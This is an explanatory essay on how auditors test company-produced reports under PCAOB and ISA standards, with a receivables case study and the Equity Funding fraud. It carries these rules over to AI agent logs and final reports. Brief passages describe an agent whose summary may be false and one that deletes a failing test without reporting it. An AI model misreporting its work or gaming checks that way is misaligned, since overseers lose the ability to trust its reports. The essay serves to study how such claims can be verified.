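# Testing information produced by the audited entity and its application to AI agent logs

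## The audit rule on company-supplied information and the records AI agents leave

In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Much of what the auditor reads comes from the company itself, including payment registers, lists of unpaid invoices, and spreadsheets exported from the accounting system. Auditors call this material "information produced by the company" or "information produced by the entity" (IPE). Because the company has an interest in the audit's outcome, auditing standards require auditors to test this information before relying on it.

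AI agents raise a similar difficulty. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools over many steps. Someone who later wants to know what the agent did can usually read a summary that the agent wrote and a log that the software running it wrote, but neither record comes from an outside party. Auditors have long dealt with this problem in company accounts, and their rules are specific enough to try on agents.

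### Why a company's report needs testing

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a manager approved every payment a company made last year. The auditor gets a list of 4,000 payments from the company, picks 60 and asks to see the approval for each. All 60 were approved. But the result covers only payments on the list. If someone left 25 unapproved payments off it, no sample from the list, however large, would include them.

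IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish regulator's edition of the international standard on audit evidence, also uses payments as an example. Its second example is about revenue. An auditor can check a revenue figure by multiplying standard prices by sales volume, but if the company supplied both, the check is only as reliable as that data.

A list the company supplies can be wrong by accident. An employee may have exported it with the wrong end date, or the report may omit a subsidiary that joined the group in June. Sometimes the error is deliberate. *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, says that management has "a unique ability to perpetrate fraud" because it is often in a position to manipulate the accounting records. The standard also says that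 even otherwise honest people can commit fraud under enough pressure. The managers whose performance the accounts measure also control the systems that produce the reports, and a fraudulent list can look exactly like one with a mistake in it, or like a correct one.

### How much evidence, and how good

The main US rules on evidence are in the PCAOB's *AS 1105*. Paragraphs .05 and .06 separate the quantity of evidence, called sufficiency, from its quality. An auditor needs more evidence where the risk of a serious error is higher, and less corroboration where the evidence is better. But more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality. In the payments example, an auditor who doubts the list gains nothing by picking 600 lines from it instead of 60.

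Appropriateness is the quality of audit evidence, and it consists of relevance and reliability. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the point at issue, which depends partly on the direction of the test. IAASA gives the example of money a company owes its suppliers. To test whether the company has overstated its debts, an auditor can start from the recorded debts and check them. That test would miss any debts left out of the records, so an auditor looking for understatement has to start elsewhere, for example with suppliers' statements or with payments the company made after the year ended.

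For reliability, paragraph .08 of the PCAOB standard ranks evidence by where it came from and how the auditor got it:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone.
- Information the company produced is more reliable when the company's controls over it work.
- Evidence the auditor obtained directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly.
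- Original documents are more reliable than copies or scans, whose reliability depends on the controls over the copying.

A control is a procedure or system setting meant to prevent or catch errors, such as a setting that stops the accounting system from paying the same invoice twice. Controls like this depend on IT general controls, which govern who has access to a system, who may change its programs and how staff run it day to day. If any clerk can rewrite the program that generates the payments list, an earlier check of that program gives little assurance that it still works correctly.

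Company information ranks low in paragraph .08, but auditors can still use it as evidence. The list opens with "In general", and IAASA describes the parallel generalizations in the international standard as "subject to important exceptions". For instance, an independent source may not know the subject. An auditor who refused all company material would have very little left to audit, since the accounting records are themselves company material. Auditors can use the ranking to judge how much work a piece of evidence needs. A payments list from a company with strong controls can be good evidence once it has been tested.

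### The two duties in paragraph .10

Paragraph .10 of the PCAOB standard requires an auditor who uses information produced by the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls over them, including IT general controls where they apply. The auditor must also evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

Accuracy means that the entries are correct, with the right amount, date and payee. Completeness means that the record contains everything it should. A third term, occurrence, means that the recorded events happened. Paragraph .10 does not mention occurrence, but paragraph .11 lists it among the claims that management makes, explicitly or implicitly, when it presents financial statements. It helps to distinguish occurrence from accuracy, even though an invented payment is in one sense a very inaccurate entry, because recording the wrong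 amount for a real payment and recording a payment that never took place are different failures with different likely causes.

The tests for these properties run in opposite directions. To test accuracy and occurrence, the auditor starts from the list and looks for outside support, such as a real invoice and a real bank transfer for the amount on line 212. To test completeness, the auditor starts from an outside source, such as the bank's record of money leaving the account, and looks for each transfer on the list. Doing only the first test would always miss the 25 payments in the example.

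Testing the controls is the other way to meet the first duty. The auditor checks the process that produced the list rather than the list itself, for example by establishing that the report program includes every payment in the system and that nobody changed the program during the year. This can take much less work if the company produces the same report every week. However, the auditor must infer that the report is right because the process works, which the direct test does not require.

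The second duty is easier to overlook. A table of monthly payment totals could be accurate and complete to the cent but useless to an auditor who wants to know who approved each payment. IAASA gives the example of performance measures that serve managers well enough but are too coarse to reveal a serious misstatement.

These requirements date from 2010, when the PCAOB adopted AS 1105, and recent changes mostly put more emphasis on technology. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) stressed controls over information technology and added a paragraph, .10A, on outside documents that the company gives the auditor in electronic form. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so for most companies 2026 is the first year under the new text.

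Answers from company staff count as evidence, but under a note to paragraph .17 of the PCAOB standard, inquiry of company personnel is never sufficient by itself to support a conclusion about an item in the accounts or about a control. The international standard is slightly softer. According to IAASA, inquiry alone "ordinarily" does not provide enough evidence that a serious misstatement is absent, though it may well produce evidence that one is present. This difference makes sense, because an auditor learns much more from a finance director who admits that a list is wrong than from one who insists that it is right.

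The other rule, in paragraph .29, applies when evidence from one source is inconsistent with evidence from another. The auditor has to do whatever work is necessary to resolve the inconsistency, and then consider how it affects the rest of the audit.

### The international standard and its revision

Outside the United States, many countries use the International Standards on Auditing, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. Paragraph 9 of ISA 500, the standard on evidence, closely matches the American rule. An auditor who uses information produced by the entity must evaluate whether it is reliable enough for the purpose. As necessary in the circumstances, this includes obtaining evidence that the information is accurate and complete, and evaluating whether it is precise and detailed enough. The option to test controls instead appears in the explanatory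 material, not in the requirement.

The IAASB is revising ISA 500. Its members unanimously approved a draft in June 2026, according to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). The IAASB (2026) published the draft on August 5 and, as of early December, is still accepting comments, which are due by December 15. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the fourth quarter of 2027 for the final text. The revised standard would apply to financial periods beginning about 18 months after approval, which suggests mid-2029 if the schedule holds.

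*IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from the Australian standard setter, the AUASB, summarizes the proposed changes. The present requirement to "consider" the relevance and reliability of information would become a requirement to "evaluate" them. The draft lists five attributes of reliability (accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility) and leaves auditors to judge which of them matter in a given case. For information from the entity, auditors would still have to look at accuracy and completeness. A new requirement would have auditors obtain evidence about reliability, either by testing the controls that address it or by other procedures. Under the draft, information becomes audit evidence only after an auditor has applied procedures to it, so the payments list would not be audit evidence until an auditor had tested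 it.

### An agent fixes a bug

The records of an AI agent are easiest to understand from a short run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, includes the example of a login system with a security flaw that appears when the password field is empty. A developer might ask an agent to fix it.

The language model at the centre of the agent can only read and write text, so a second piece of software, the harness, opens files and runs programs for it. The harness sends the model the developer's request and a list of the available tools, and the model replies with a request to read the file that handles logins. The harness opens the file and sends back the contents. The model then writes a correction, which the harness saves, and a request to run the project's tests. The harness runs them and sends back the output. Finally, the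 model writes a message to the developer stating that the login system now rejects empty passwords and that all tests pass.

Throughout, the harness writes each message, tool call and tool output to a file called the agent log, or transcript. Anthropic defines a transcript as "the complete record" of an attempt at a task. That reasonably describes what the file is for, but an auditor would want to test whether a particular file is complete.

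### Three records and their writers

After the run the developer may have up to three kinds of record to go on.

| Record | Who writes it | In the bug-fix run | In other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final report | The agent | The closing message that the hole is gone and all tests pass | "I have paid the 14 approved invoices" |
| Agent log | The harness | The file of messages, tool calls and tool outputs | The same |
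| Independent record | A party or system that neither the agent nor its harness controls | The results from a separate server that runs the tests itself | A mail gateway's list of delivered emails; a bank's list of payments |

The final report is the most readable of the three and the furthest from the events. It is the agent's own account of its work, and it may be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may end by telling the customer the flight is booked, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Someone has to check the database to find out whether the agent's statement is true.

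The log is closer to events, but it mixes text from different authors, which is easy to miss because it can look like neutral machine output. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, had five harnesses run fourteen bug-fixing tasks and then sorted the contents of the records by author. Some passages were the agent's own words, which they call narration. Others were tool outputs that the harness had recorded. So when a log contains "all tests pass", it matters a good deal whether the model wrote it or the test program printed it. Even if the program printed it, the reader is trusting the harness to have copied the output faithfully.

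In practice, the software that runs an AI agent is usually the only source of records about what the agent did. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting that software, and found none. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log that the running software wrote. A language model read each framework's source code and cited the file and line behind every verdict. A model from another vendor repeated the exercise and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, giving partial credit on the last. No human annotator rechecked this particular property, so one or two verdicts could be wrong, but the overall result seems unlikely to change.

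Independent records exist outside the agent's software. If an agent sends an email, the company's mail gateway logs the delivery; if it pays a supplier, the bank records the payment. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that anyone who makes a claim about an agent should name the records that would settle it and who writes each one, because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. Zhao also borrows the distinction between occurrence and completeness from international auditing standards and applies it to agents' actions.

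"Independent" in AS 1105 means independent of the company, but for an agent log, the first concern is independence from the agent and its harness. A mail gateway that the company's own IT department runs is independent of the agent but not of the company. It is a good check on the agent, but a financial auditor would still treat its log as information produced by the company. A bank is independent of both the agent and the company.

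### Applying paragraph .10 to agents

If a company uses an agent to process invoices and its auditor wants to use the agent's log as evidence, paragraph .10 should apply as written, because the log is information the company produced. The bug-fix run doesn't involve auditing anyone's accounts, so there the rule is only a model that a careful developer might copy.

Some writers on AI would reject the log without testing it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for grading how independent an audit of an agent is, concludes that an audit built on self-reported logs is "a narrative, not evidence". This seems a fair description of an untested log, but as a general rule it is stricter than the one financial auditors follow, since they constantly use self-reported information and put their effort into testing it. The proposal is more convincing when it warns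 that two agents built on the same underlying model count as one opinion when they confirm each other. This is close to the PCAOB's point that more evidence of the same poor type does not help.

For the final report, the first duty would mean checking that what the agent wrote is correct (for example, that all the tests passed) and that it left out nothing important, such as a test it deleted because the test kept failing. The report might be unusable under the second duty alone, since "fixed the login bug" is too vague for most purposes. Asking the agent whether its report is correct would not help much either. The note to paragraph .17 does not strictly apply, because an agent is not company personnel, but the reasoning behind it carries over well enough.

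Comparing the agent's final report with the log would catch a summary that contradicts the logged run, but the check would then depend on the log, which would need testing too. Someone would have to test whether each logged tool call took place, whether the recorded outputs are the ones the tools returned, and whether any calls are missing. The alternative under paragraph .10 would be to test the controls over the log, starting with who can change the harness's code and who can edit the log file. Which comparisons or working controls would be needed to make an agent's report or log as usable as a tested payments list?

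## Case 1: testing a report of unpaid customer invoices

A receivables ageing report lists a company's unpaid customer invoices and sorts them by how long each is overdue. Nearly every company that sells on credit can produce one, so it is a familiar example of what testing under paragraph .10 involves, useful to work through before trying anything similar on an agent's log.

Suppose a fictional wholesale group with four subsidiaries closes its accounts on December 31, 2025. The group's ledger, its main accounting record, shows that customers owe it $4,930,000. The auditor asks for the ageing report to pick customers and write to them to confirm what they owe. The auditor also needs the report to check the allowance for doubtful debts, which is the group's estimate of how much of this money it will never receive. The group calculates the allowance by applying a loss rate to each age band,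 from 1% for invoices not yet due to 50% for those more than 90 days late.

To pick customers, the auditor needs a list that includes every invoice and shows the right amounts. Checking the allowance also requires the right invoice ages.

### Four places where errors enter

The group's credit controller selects the ageing report from a menu in the accounting system, chooses settings, runs the report and saves the result as a spreadsheet for the auditor. This can go wrong in four places.

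The source data are the invoice records in the system's database. If a clerk typed $8,610 for an invoice of $6,810, or gave a customer 90 days to pay when the contract allows 30, the report will repeat the mistake.

The query is the code that selects records from the database and calculates each invoice's age. A programmer may have used the wrong date field, or excluded foreign-currency invoices and forgotten about it. Unlike a typing mistake, an error in the query affects every invoice that meets the same condition, every time anyone runs the report.

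The parameters are the settings the user chooses for each run, such as the cut-off date and the subsidiaries to include. A query that gave a correct report in November can give a wrong one in December because someone left a box unticked.

Finally, exporting the report to a spreadsheet can introduce errors. The spreadsheet software may store some amounts as text, which its sum function then skips, or read November 5 as May 11. Once the file is on the controller's computer, anyone with access to it can also delete a row or overwrite a figure, and the system's access rules no longer protect it.

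These errors may not be visible in the finished report. Singleton (2014), in *IS Audit Basics*, a column for auditors of computer systems, warns against the "leap of faith" of trusting a report because the printout looks neat. When there is no outside data to compare a report against, Singleton recommends checking that the query reads the right data file, that the date and transaction-type filters are correct, and that the company controls changes to the report.

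### The report is $117,700 short

The spreadsheet has 1,204 invoices, which total $4,812,300. The ledger has $4,930,000. The difference is $117,700, or about 2.4% of the ledger balance.

The auditor starts with the export because export errors are the easiest to rule out. The 1,204 lines add up to $4,812,300, and the report on the controller's screen has the same total and number of lines, so the export did not lose anything. Next, the auditor watches the controller run the report again. On the settings screen, the controller has ticked three of the four subsidiaries. With the fourth ticked, the report lists 1,237 invoices totalling $4,930,000. The 33 extra invoices all belong to the fourth subsidiary and add up to $117,700.

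The difference between two totals is a net figure, so finding the unticked box is not enough to explain it. If the report had omitted $140,000 of invoices and listed another $22,300 twice, the gap would also have been $117,700. The auditor therefore has to add up the 33 invoices and check that the other 1,204 appear unchanged in the new run. Without this work, the auditor would have only the controller's plausible explanation, and inquiry alone is not sufficient.

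Many companies do this reconciliation themselves every month, and an auditor can use their work. Singleton adds that a reconciliation is valid only if someone researches, explains and resolves the differences promptly. Twelve monthly reconciliations, each with an unexplained difference of around $100,000, would be evidence of a problem rather than of a reliable report.

Leaving the subsidiary out of the report damaged the audit, because the auditor could not have picked any of that subsidiary's customers to write to. It did not by itself make the accounts wrong, because the ledger in this example was right. If the company had also used the incomplete report to calculate its allowance, the accounts would have been wrong too.

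### The total agrees but the ages are wrong

If the controller had ticked all four subsidiaries the first time, the report would have listed 1,237 invoices and agreed with the ledger to the dollar. It would then have been complete when measured against the ledger.

This time the error is in the query. Customers have 30 days to pay from the invoice date, but the query counts the 30 days from the last change to the invoice record. For most invoices these dates are the same, so most of the ages are right. The company issued invoice 20417, for $18,600, on July 14, so it fell due on August 13 and was 140 days overdue at the end of the year. But a clerk corrected the customer's address in the record on December 9, so the query gives a due date of January 8 and the report lists the invoice as not yet due. At the company's loss rates, the invoice adds $186 to the allowance instead of $9,300.

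The table shows the effect across all 1,237 invoices, again with constructed figures.

| Days overdue | Amount in the report | Amount using correct dates | Loss rate | Allowance from the report | Allowance using correct dates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Not yet due | $3,400,000 | $2,900,000 | 1% | $34,000 | $29,000 |
| 1–30 | $900,000 | $950,000 | 3% | $27,000 | $28,500 |
| 31–60 | $380,000 | $480,000 | 10% | $38,000 | $48,000 |
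| 61–90 | $150,000 | $260,000 | 25% | $37,500 | $65,000 |
| Over 90 | $100,000 | $340,000 | 50% | $50,000 | $170,000 |
| Total | $4,930,000 | $4,930,000 | | $186,500 | $340,500 |

The allowance is $154,000 too low, so the company's profit before tax is $154,000 too high. This is worse than the $117,700 gap, which anyone comparing two totals would have noticed. The error affects old debts, perhaps because clerks tend to reopen an invoice record when a customer disputes the bill or asks for another copy, and those customers often pay late or not at all.

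The report passes the completeness test but fails the accuracy test, so it can't support the allowance. The auditor could still use it to choose customers and confirm their balances, since the names and amounts are correct. Singleton points out that data can be reliable for one purpose and unreliable for another, because different purposes depend on different fields.

### Recalculation, reperformance and reading the query

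How would an auditor find the wrong date? There are three common techniques, and each can miss things that another would catch.

Recalculation means redoing the arithmetic. Adding up the age bands would not reveal the error here, because they sum to the right total. Recalculating the age of each invoice is more useful, and a spreadsheet can do all 1,237 in a few seconds. If the report includes the issue date, the result for invoice 20417 is 140 days overdue and the error is obvious. If it includes only the date that the query used, the recalculated ages will match the report even where they are wrong, because the test checks only the subtraction.

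Reperformance means producing the report again independently. The auditor gets a copy of the invoice records, writes a new query that counts from the issue date, and compares its output with the company's report line by line. This would identify every invoice in the wrong band. It would not catch the invoice that the clerk entered as $8,610 instead of $6,810, because both queries read the same record. The auditor might also misunderstand the data in the same way the company's programmer did. Rerunning the company's own report, as in the case of the missing subsidiary, is a weaker version of this test. It can catch a bad setting but not an error in the query.

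The auditor can also inspect the query. One line calculates the due date from a field that records the last change, and a reader who knows what to look for will see the problem at once. Reading the query also covers conditions too rare to turn up in a sample, such as special treatment for one customer. However, the auditor has to know what the fields hold, since a field called "invoice date" may contain the date of entry. The auditor also has to know that this version of the query produced the report, which depends on the company's controls over program changes. Case 7 covers testing controls.

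An auditor would rarely need all of this for one report. Checking the settings and the total might be enough for a standard report that thousands of companies use without modification, but a custom query that one employee wrote quickly needs more testing.

### Which end to start from

The tests so far compare the report with other records in the accounting system, so they do not establish that any customer received goods. The auditor needs source documents for that, and what the test shows depends on whether the auditor starts from the report or from the documents.

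Suppose the auditor picks 25 invoices from the report and asks for the customer's order and signed delivery note for each. (Case 8 covers how many items to pick.) Checking the invoices against these documents tests occurrence and accuracy but, like the sample from the payments list, it cannot reveal invoices missing from the report.

To look for omissions, the auditor has to start from the deliveries. Suppose the outside carrier that ships the group's goods supplies a list of its deliveries for the last three months of the year, and the auditor picks 40. Each delivery should have led to an invoice, and any invoice still unpaid on December 31 should be on the ageing report. Bank records show that customers had paid for 28 of the 40 by that date. Of the other 12, 11 are on the report. The missing one is a delivery on December 29, worth $6,450 according to the customer's order, that nobody ever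 invoiced.

None of the earlier tests would have detected the missing invoice. It is absent from the report, the invoice records and the ledger, so the totals agree, and even a perfect query would leave it out. The ledger should have shown $4,936,450. Reconciling the report to the ledger is useful, but it tests only whether the report is complete relative to the ledger, not whether the report includes everything customers owe.

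The list of deliveries also has to be complete. If the controller had exported it for the auditor with the same three subsidiaries selected, the fourth would be missing from both lists and the auditor would find nothing wrong. Auditors therefore sometimes use consecutively numbered delivery notes, because a gap in the numbers shows that a note is missing.

Singleton describes an auditor who has doubts about a list of customer accounts and compensates by confirming a high percentage of the accounts, such as 80%. The confirmations provide evidence that the list is accurate, but no evidence that it is complete.

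If the list can't be made reliable, Singleton's alternative is to look at subsequent payments, which are those customers made after the end of the year. If a customer paid one of the 33 invoices in January, the payment would appear in the bank's records but match nothing on the ageing report. This is a good way to find omitted invoices that customers later paid, but it helps much less with those they didn't pay, which matter most for the allowance.

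Some transactions have no source documents. For example, a customer may order and download a product through a website, leaving traces only in the seller's own systems. Singleton considers internal controls critical for such transactions. Many of an AI agent's actions, such as reading a file, also have no source documents.

### Why outside data is stronger

Singleton regards comparison with information independent of the computer system as the best test of a report, and comparison with the system's own database as the fallback when such information is not readily available. Independent information is better because a report repeats any errors in its database. For the customer whom the clerk gave 90 days to pay instead of the 30 in the contract, the database shows 90 days, as do the report and any other report the auditor produces from the same records. Comparing them would not reveal the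 error.

The same is true of an invented invoice once someone has entered it in the system. Agreement between two records is evidence only to the extent that they could have disagreed. If an AI agent's harness writes both a detailed transcript and a shorter activity list, comparing them may reveal a fault in one of the files, but a tool call that the harness never recorded will be missing from both.

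Data from "outside the system" can still come from inside the company. Singleton gives the example of a manufacturer that bills at a standard rate. An auditor can use its production records to estimate what the billings should be. The company produces those records too, so they also need testing, but they are useful because an error in the billing system would not normally affect them, and a dishonest accountant would have to falsify both.

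The PCAOB staff publication *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) distinguishes information produced by the company, such as shipping documents it creates, from information from external sources, such as purchase orders that customers submit and bank records of their payments. It also repeats factors from the PCAOB's standard on analytical procedures, which test a figure by comparing it with what other data would predict. These factors include whether the data came from outside the company and whether people inside the company who supplied the data were independent of those responsible for the amount under audit. So a delivery record from the wholesaler's warehouse is better evidence than one from its billing department, and the carrier's own record is better still.

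Outside data has practical drawbacks. The carrier may take weeks to reply, its list may cover other customers' goods, and its references may not match the wholesaler's invoice numbers. The list also does not show prices. A sensible auditor would probably use the carrier's list to look for missing invoices, customers' orders and contracts to check amounts and payment terms, and a new query to check the invoices' ages.

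### What inspectors have found

These tests are not difficult for auditors, but audit firms have often failed to do them properly. PCAOB inspectors review parts of selected audits after the firms have issued their opinions. If the inspectors still see a potential deficiency after discussing it with the firm, they write a comment form, to which the firm can respond. According to PCAOB staff, about 17% of all comment forms in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles included deficiencies in how auditors tested the accuracy and completeness of company information or other data and reports, including those from outside service providers, or the controls over them.

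The 17% is a share of comment forms, and one audit can produce several forms or none. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky. The figure therefore shows that this type of problem was common among those inspectors raised, but not that 17% of audits relied on untested reports.

One of the staff's examples resembles the wholesaler's missing subsidiary. Auditors picked items for detailed testing from a company list without doing enough to test whether the list was complete or to test the controls over its completeness. Some did this even for accounts where they had identified a significant risk. In another example, auditors failed to test the data behind specialists' estimates, such as the data on participants in a pension plan. If the company supplies the wrong employee ages, an actuary can do the calculation correctly and still get the wrong liability.

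Similar problems appear in the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Some audit teams did not test the accuracy and completeness of year-end inventory lists. Others did not sufficiently test the reports behind banks' allowances for credit losses, which are a larger version of the wholesaler's allowance. A third group selected journal entries (individual postings to the accounts) to examine for fraud from a list they had not sufficiently tested for completeness. That failure seems especially serious because a manager who had made a fraudulent entry would have good reason to leave it off the list.

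The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. Three had deficiencies serious enough for Part I.A, which lists audits in which the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. In one of the three, the firm had not sufficiently tested data or reports that it used to test the accounts themselves. The same deficiency appeared in two of the 63 audits reviewed in 2024 and three of the 56 reviewed in 2023.

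The 2025 case involved a materials company that recorded its revenue net of customer discounts. Deloitte had already identified revenue as a fraud risk when it used a company report to test one of the discount programs, but it didn't test the report's accuracy or the controls over that accuracy. At another client, a financial company, some revenue depended on when a contract took effect. Deloitte tested controls over that revenue but none over the accuracy of the dates those controls used, which is much the same weakness as in the wholesaler's ageing report.

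Deloitte's numbers are too small to establish a trend, and the PCAOB cautions that its results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms, because inspectors look at different audits and different parts of them. However, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) reports that, across the profession, the share of inspected audits with any Part I.A deficiency fell from 38% in 2024 to 23% in 2025, and from 20% to 8% for the four largest US firms.

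It is not yet clear why. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) notes that progress sped up as the rate approached zero, when one would expect it to slow. According to Jha, the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said the regulator was itself working to identify the factors behind the results. The rates cover every type of serious deficiency, so they can't show how much better firms have become at testing reports in particular.

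An untested report may also turn out to be correct. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, by the Center for Audit Quality, an audit industry body, stresses that deficiencies rarely lead a company to restate its accounts, and says this happened in only one of 312 audits inspected in 2025. (That count must cover only some of the firms, since Jha gives a total of 780 audits.) This is only partly reassuring because, as the PCAOB explains in the Deloitte report, its inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong. They have the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but no direct access to its books. The audit firm usually has to do more work to find out. The PCAOB says this work sometimes confirms the original opinion and sometimes uncovers a material misstatement that the auditor had missed.

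## Case 2: Equity Funding's false insurance policies

The errors in the receivables report were accidental, but managers at the Equity Funding Corporation of America deliberately falsified records and then gave auditors documents to match. The Los Angeles company, which sold life insurance and mutual fund shares, collapsed in the spring of 1973. Fortune (2025) puts investors' losses at $300 million.

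The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) appointed a committee to study the case. The AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) draws on the bankruptcy trustee's reports and on interviews with investigators and remaining staff. It measures the false policies by the amount of life insurance they supposedly provided. At the end of 1971, about $1.3 billion of the $2.2 billion of insurance on the books of Equity Funding Life, the group's insurance subsidiary, was fictitious. A year later, about $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion was fictitious, or roughly two-thirds.

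### Why invent a policy?

Equity Funding Life profited from false policies because it passed most of its policies on to other insurers, a common practice called reinsurance. A false policy would normally make an insurer look poorer, since a policy is a promise to pay, but the reinsurer took over responsibility for future claims and paid about 180% of the first year's premium. Equity Funding Life kept the customer's first premium as part of that sum and received the other 80% in cash. A policy with a $400 premium therefore brought in $320 from the reinsurer, whether or not the customer existed.

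From the second year, Equity Funding Life had to hand over 90% of the renewal premiums, according to Robertson (1973) in *Those daring young con men of equity funding*, or $360 a year on the same policy. An invented customer paid nothing, so the company raised the money by inventing more customers. If no invented customers died or cancelled, 100 false policies in the first year would require about 113 new ones in the second and 239 in the third. An accountant did a more realistic calculation for Robertson, starting with policies worth $1 million in premiums, and found that the company would need to invent over $3.7 billion of insurance in the tenth year alone.

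An older fraud involved loans. In the company's main product, a customer bought mutual fund shares, pledged them as security for a loan, and used the loan to pay the insurance premium. A separate sales subsidiary recorded the loans as assets. According to the AICPA committee, this fraud began as early as 1964, and by the end of 1972 about $61 million of the loans, or 61%, were fictitious.

### Policies in the computer

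The false policies were in the same computer files as the real ones. Robertson reports that they carried the code "Department 99", which the company said was a mass-marketing operation. The company never mailed a bill for any Department 99 policy, and some data-processing employees noticed. The people running the fraud needed some way to tell the false policies from the real ones, and an auditor who had compared the policy file with the billing file might have been able to tell them apart too.

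In 1972 staff used the computer to rebuild Equity Funding Life's journals, policy files and ledger for the entire year. This spread the false entries over twelve months, so no single month showed a suspicious jump. Staff also invented cancellations and deaths among the fictitious customers, mainly to deceive the reinsurers. An auditor who then compared the policy list with the ledger would have been comparing two records produced by the same rewriting.

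The AICPA committee called the case a "computer-assisted fraud" because the main false entries were ordinary bookkeeping entries prepared by hand. The computer saved an enormous amount of clerical work in creating the supporting detail. People from outside the computer department had access to the machines, programs and files, and they did much of this processing. Auditors today would call this a failure of IT general controls.

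### What the auditors asked for

An auditor testing the policy list would select some policies and ask for their files. Each file should have held a copy of the policy, the customer's application and a medical report. When the selection included a false policy, staff forged these papers or supplied those of a real policy that had since ended. They apparently prepared the papers only when auditors asked for them.

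The company later tried to create files before anyone requested them. Robertson describes a small office on North Maple Drive where a few young women, who seem not to have understood what the work was for, made up applications and health records. They were supposed to produce a file for every false policy, but they were far from finished when the fraud was discovered.

Checking invoices against orders and signed delivery notes was a reasonable test of occurrence in the receivables case. The same kind of test was weak here because the people who had invented the policies also supplied the files, so it showed only that the company could produce a file in the time the auditor allowed. An auditor who took files straight from the cabinets without notice would have been harder to deceive. In early 1971, accountants from Peat, Marwick, Mitchell checked policies for one of the reinsurers and found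 problems with more than 20% of their sample, including missing files.

For the 1972 audit, staff gave the loan auditors a printed list of individual loans that reached the false total by including real loans several times. Robertson says that about 20,000 real customer accounts became 50,000. To hide the repetition, staff left out borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. An auditor who picked a line could usually trace it to a genuine promissory note with a genuine signature, although more than half the lines were repeats. If the auditor picked the same loan twice, staff offered the papers of another loan with the same balance and the same last three digits, or forged a set.

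### Letters that never reached an outsider

Auditors also tried to get answers from people other than management. Levin, the executive in charge of insurance, had forbidden them to write to policyholders, saying letters would "upset the salesmen". Peat, Marwick therefore wrote to the salesmen who had supposedly sold the questionable policies. It sent about 66 letters to the company's branch offices, and 49 came back confirming the sales. One participant in the fraud, who spoke to Robertson, had the impression that head office had told the branches the letters were a mistake and they should simply confirm them.

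For the loans, the auditors chose about 2,000 customers to contact directly. Someone involved in the fraud obtained the selection, used the computer to find the duplicates, and replaced their names and addresses with others. Some of the new names and addresses belonged to friends who were willing to send back a confirmation.

The company went further to support its claim to $24 million of bonds that did not exist. It rented an office in Chicago under a name close to that of a real bank. When the auditors asked the bank to confirm the bonds, staff addressed the request to the rented office, where an Equity Funding officer apparently signed it and sent it back. In each case the auditors received a reply that looked like outside evidence, but the company had chosen who would write it.

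### Tests that could have exposed the fraud

A former employee, Ronald Secrist, exposed the fraud by telling the New York insurance regulator and a securities analyst about it on March 7, 1973. Examiners from Illinois arrived at the company's offices on March 12, and one from California followed the next week. In papers attached to his testimony, *Statement of the Honorable Ray Garrett, Jr* (1973), Garrett, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), stated that by March 30 neither state's examiners had found a bogus policy or other falsified record there.

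Two simple outside checks worked almost at once. On March 30, Illinois examiners visited the real bank in Chicago and learned it had never held the bonds. At about the same time, the company's auditors telephoned people listed as policyholders, and only six of the 35 they reached confirmed that they had the policies. This was ample evidence that something was badly wrong, but it doesn't estimate the overall share of false policies, because the auditors were working from employees' tips about suspicious blocks of policies.

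Contacting reinsurers would probably have been much less useful. A reinsurer could have confirmed that it had taken on a policy and paid for it, but this was true even of the false policies. Reinsurers kept their own records, but their information about customers came only from Equity Funding Life, so those records were not independent evidence that the customers existed.

An insurer that had dealt with customers directly was a better source. In 1966, before Equity Funding owned an insurance company, it sold policies for other insurers, mostly Pennsylvania Life. Equity Funding later reported selling $226.3 million of insurance that year, but Pennsylvania Life reported that Equity Funding had sold only $58.6 million of its policies. Both figures were in published prospectuses, yet Robertson writes that no auditor or regulator seems to have noticed the mismatch until a newspaper reported it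 in April 1973.

Equity Funding Life, the insurance subsidiary, received no cash from customers in the first year of a policy sold with a loan, because the premium and the sales commission cancelled each other out. Later premiums went through an account with its sister company, and the parent settled the balance in one lump sum. The subsidiary's auditors at Haskins & Sells took the continuing premium income as the best proof that the policyholders existed. But in 1971 the parent settled the account with a real transfer of $16 million, which it recorded in its own books as the purchase of an investment. The subsidiary did receive the money, but the deposit was not evidence that any customer had paid a premium. Following the cash would have helped if the auditors had traced individual policies to individual payments or loans, using both companies' records.

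Those records might well have exposed the fraud. The AICPA committee found that the false policies and the false loans were two separate schemes, and that nobody had made the entries in the two subsidiaries' books match. A false policy should have had a corresponding loan, but often would have had none.

### Were the standards inadequate, or the audits?

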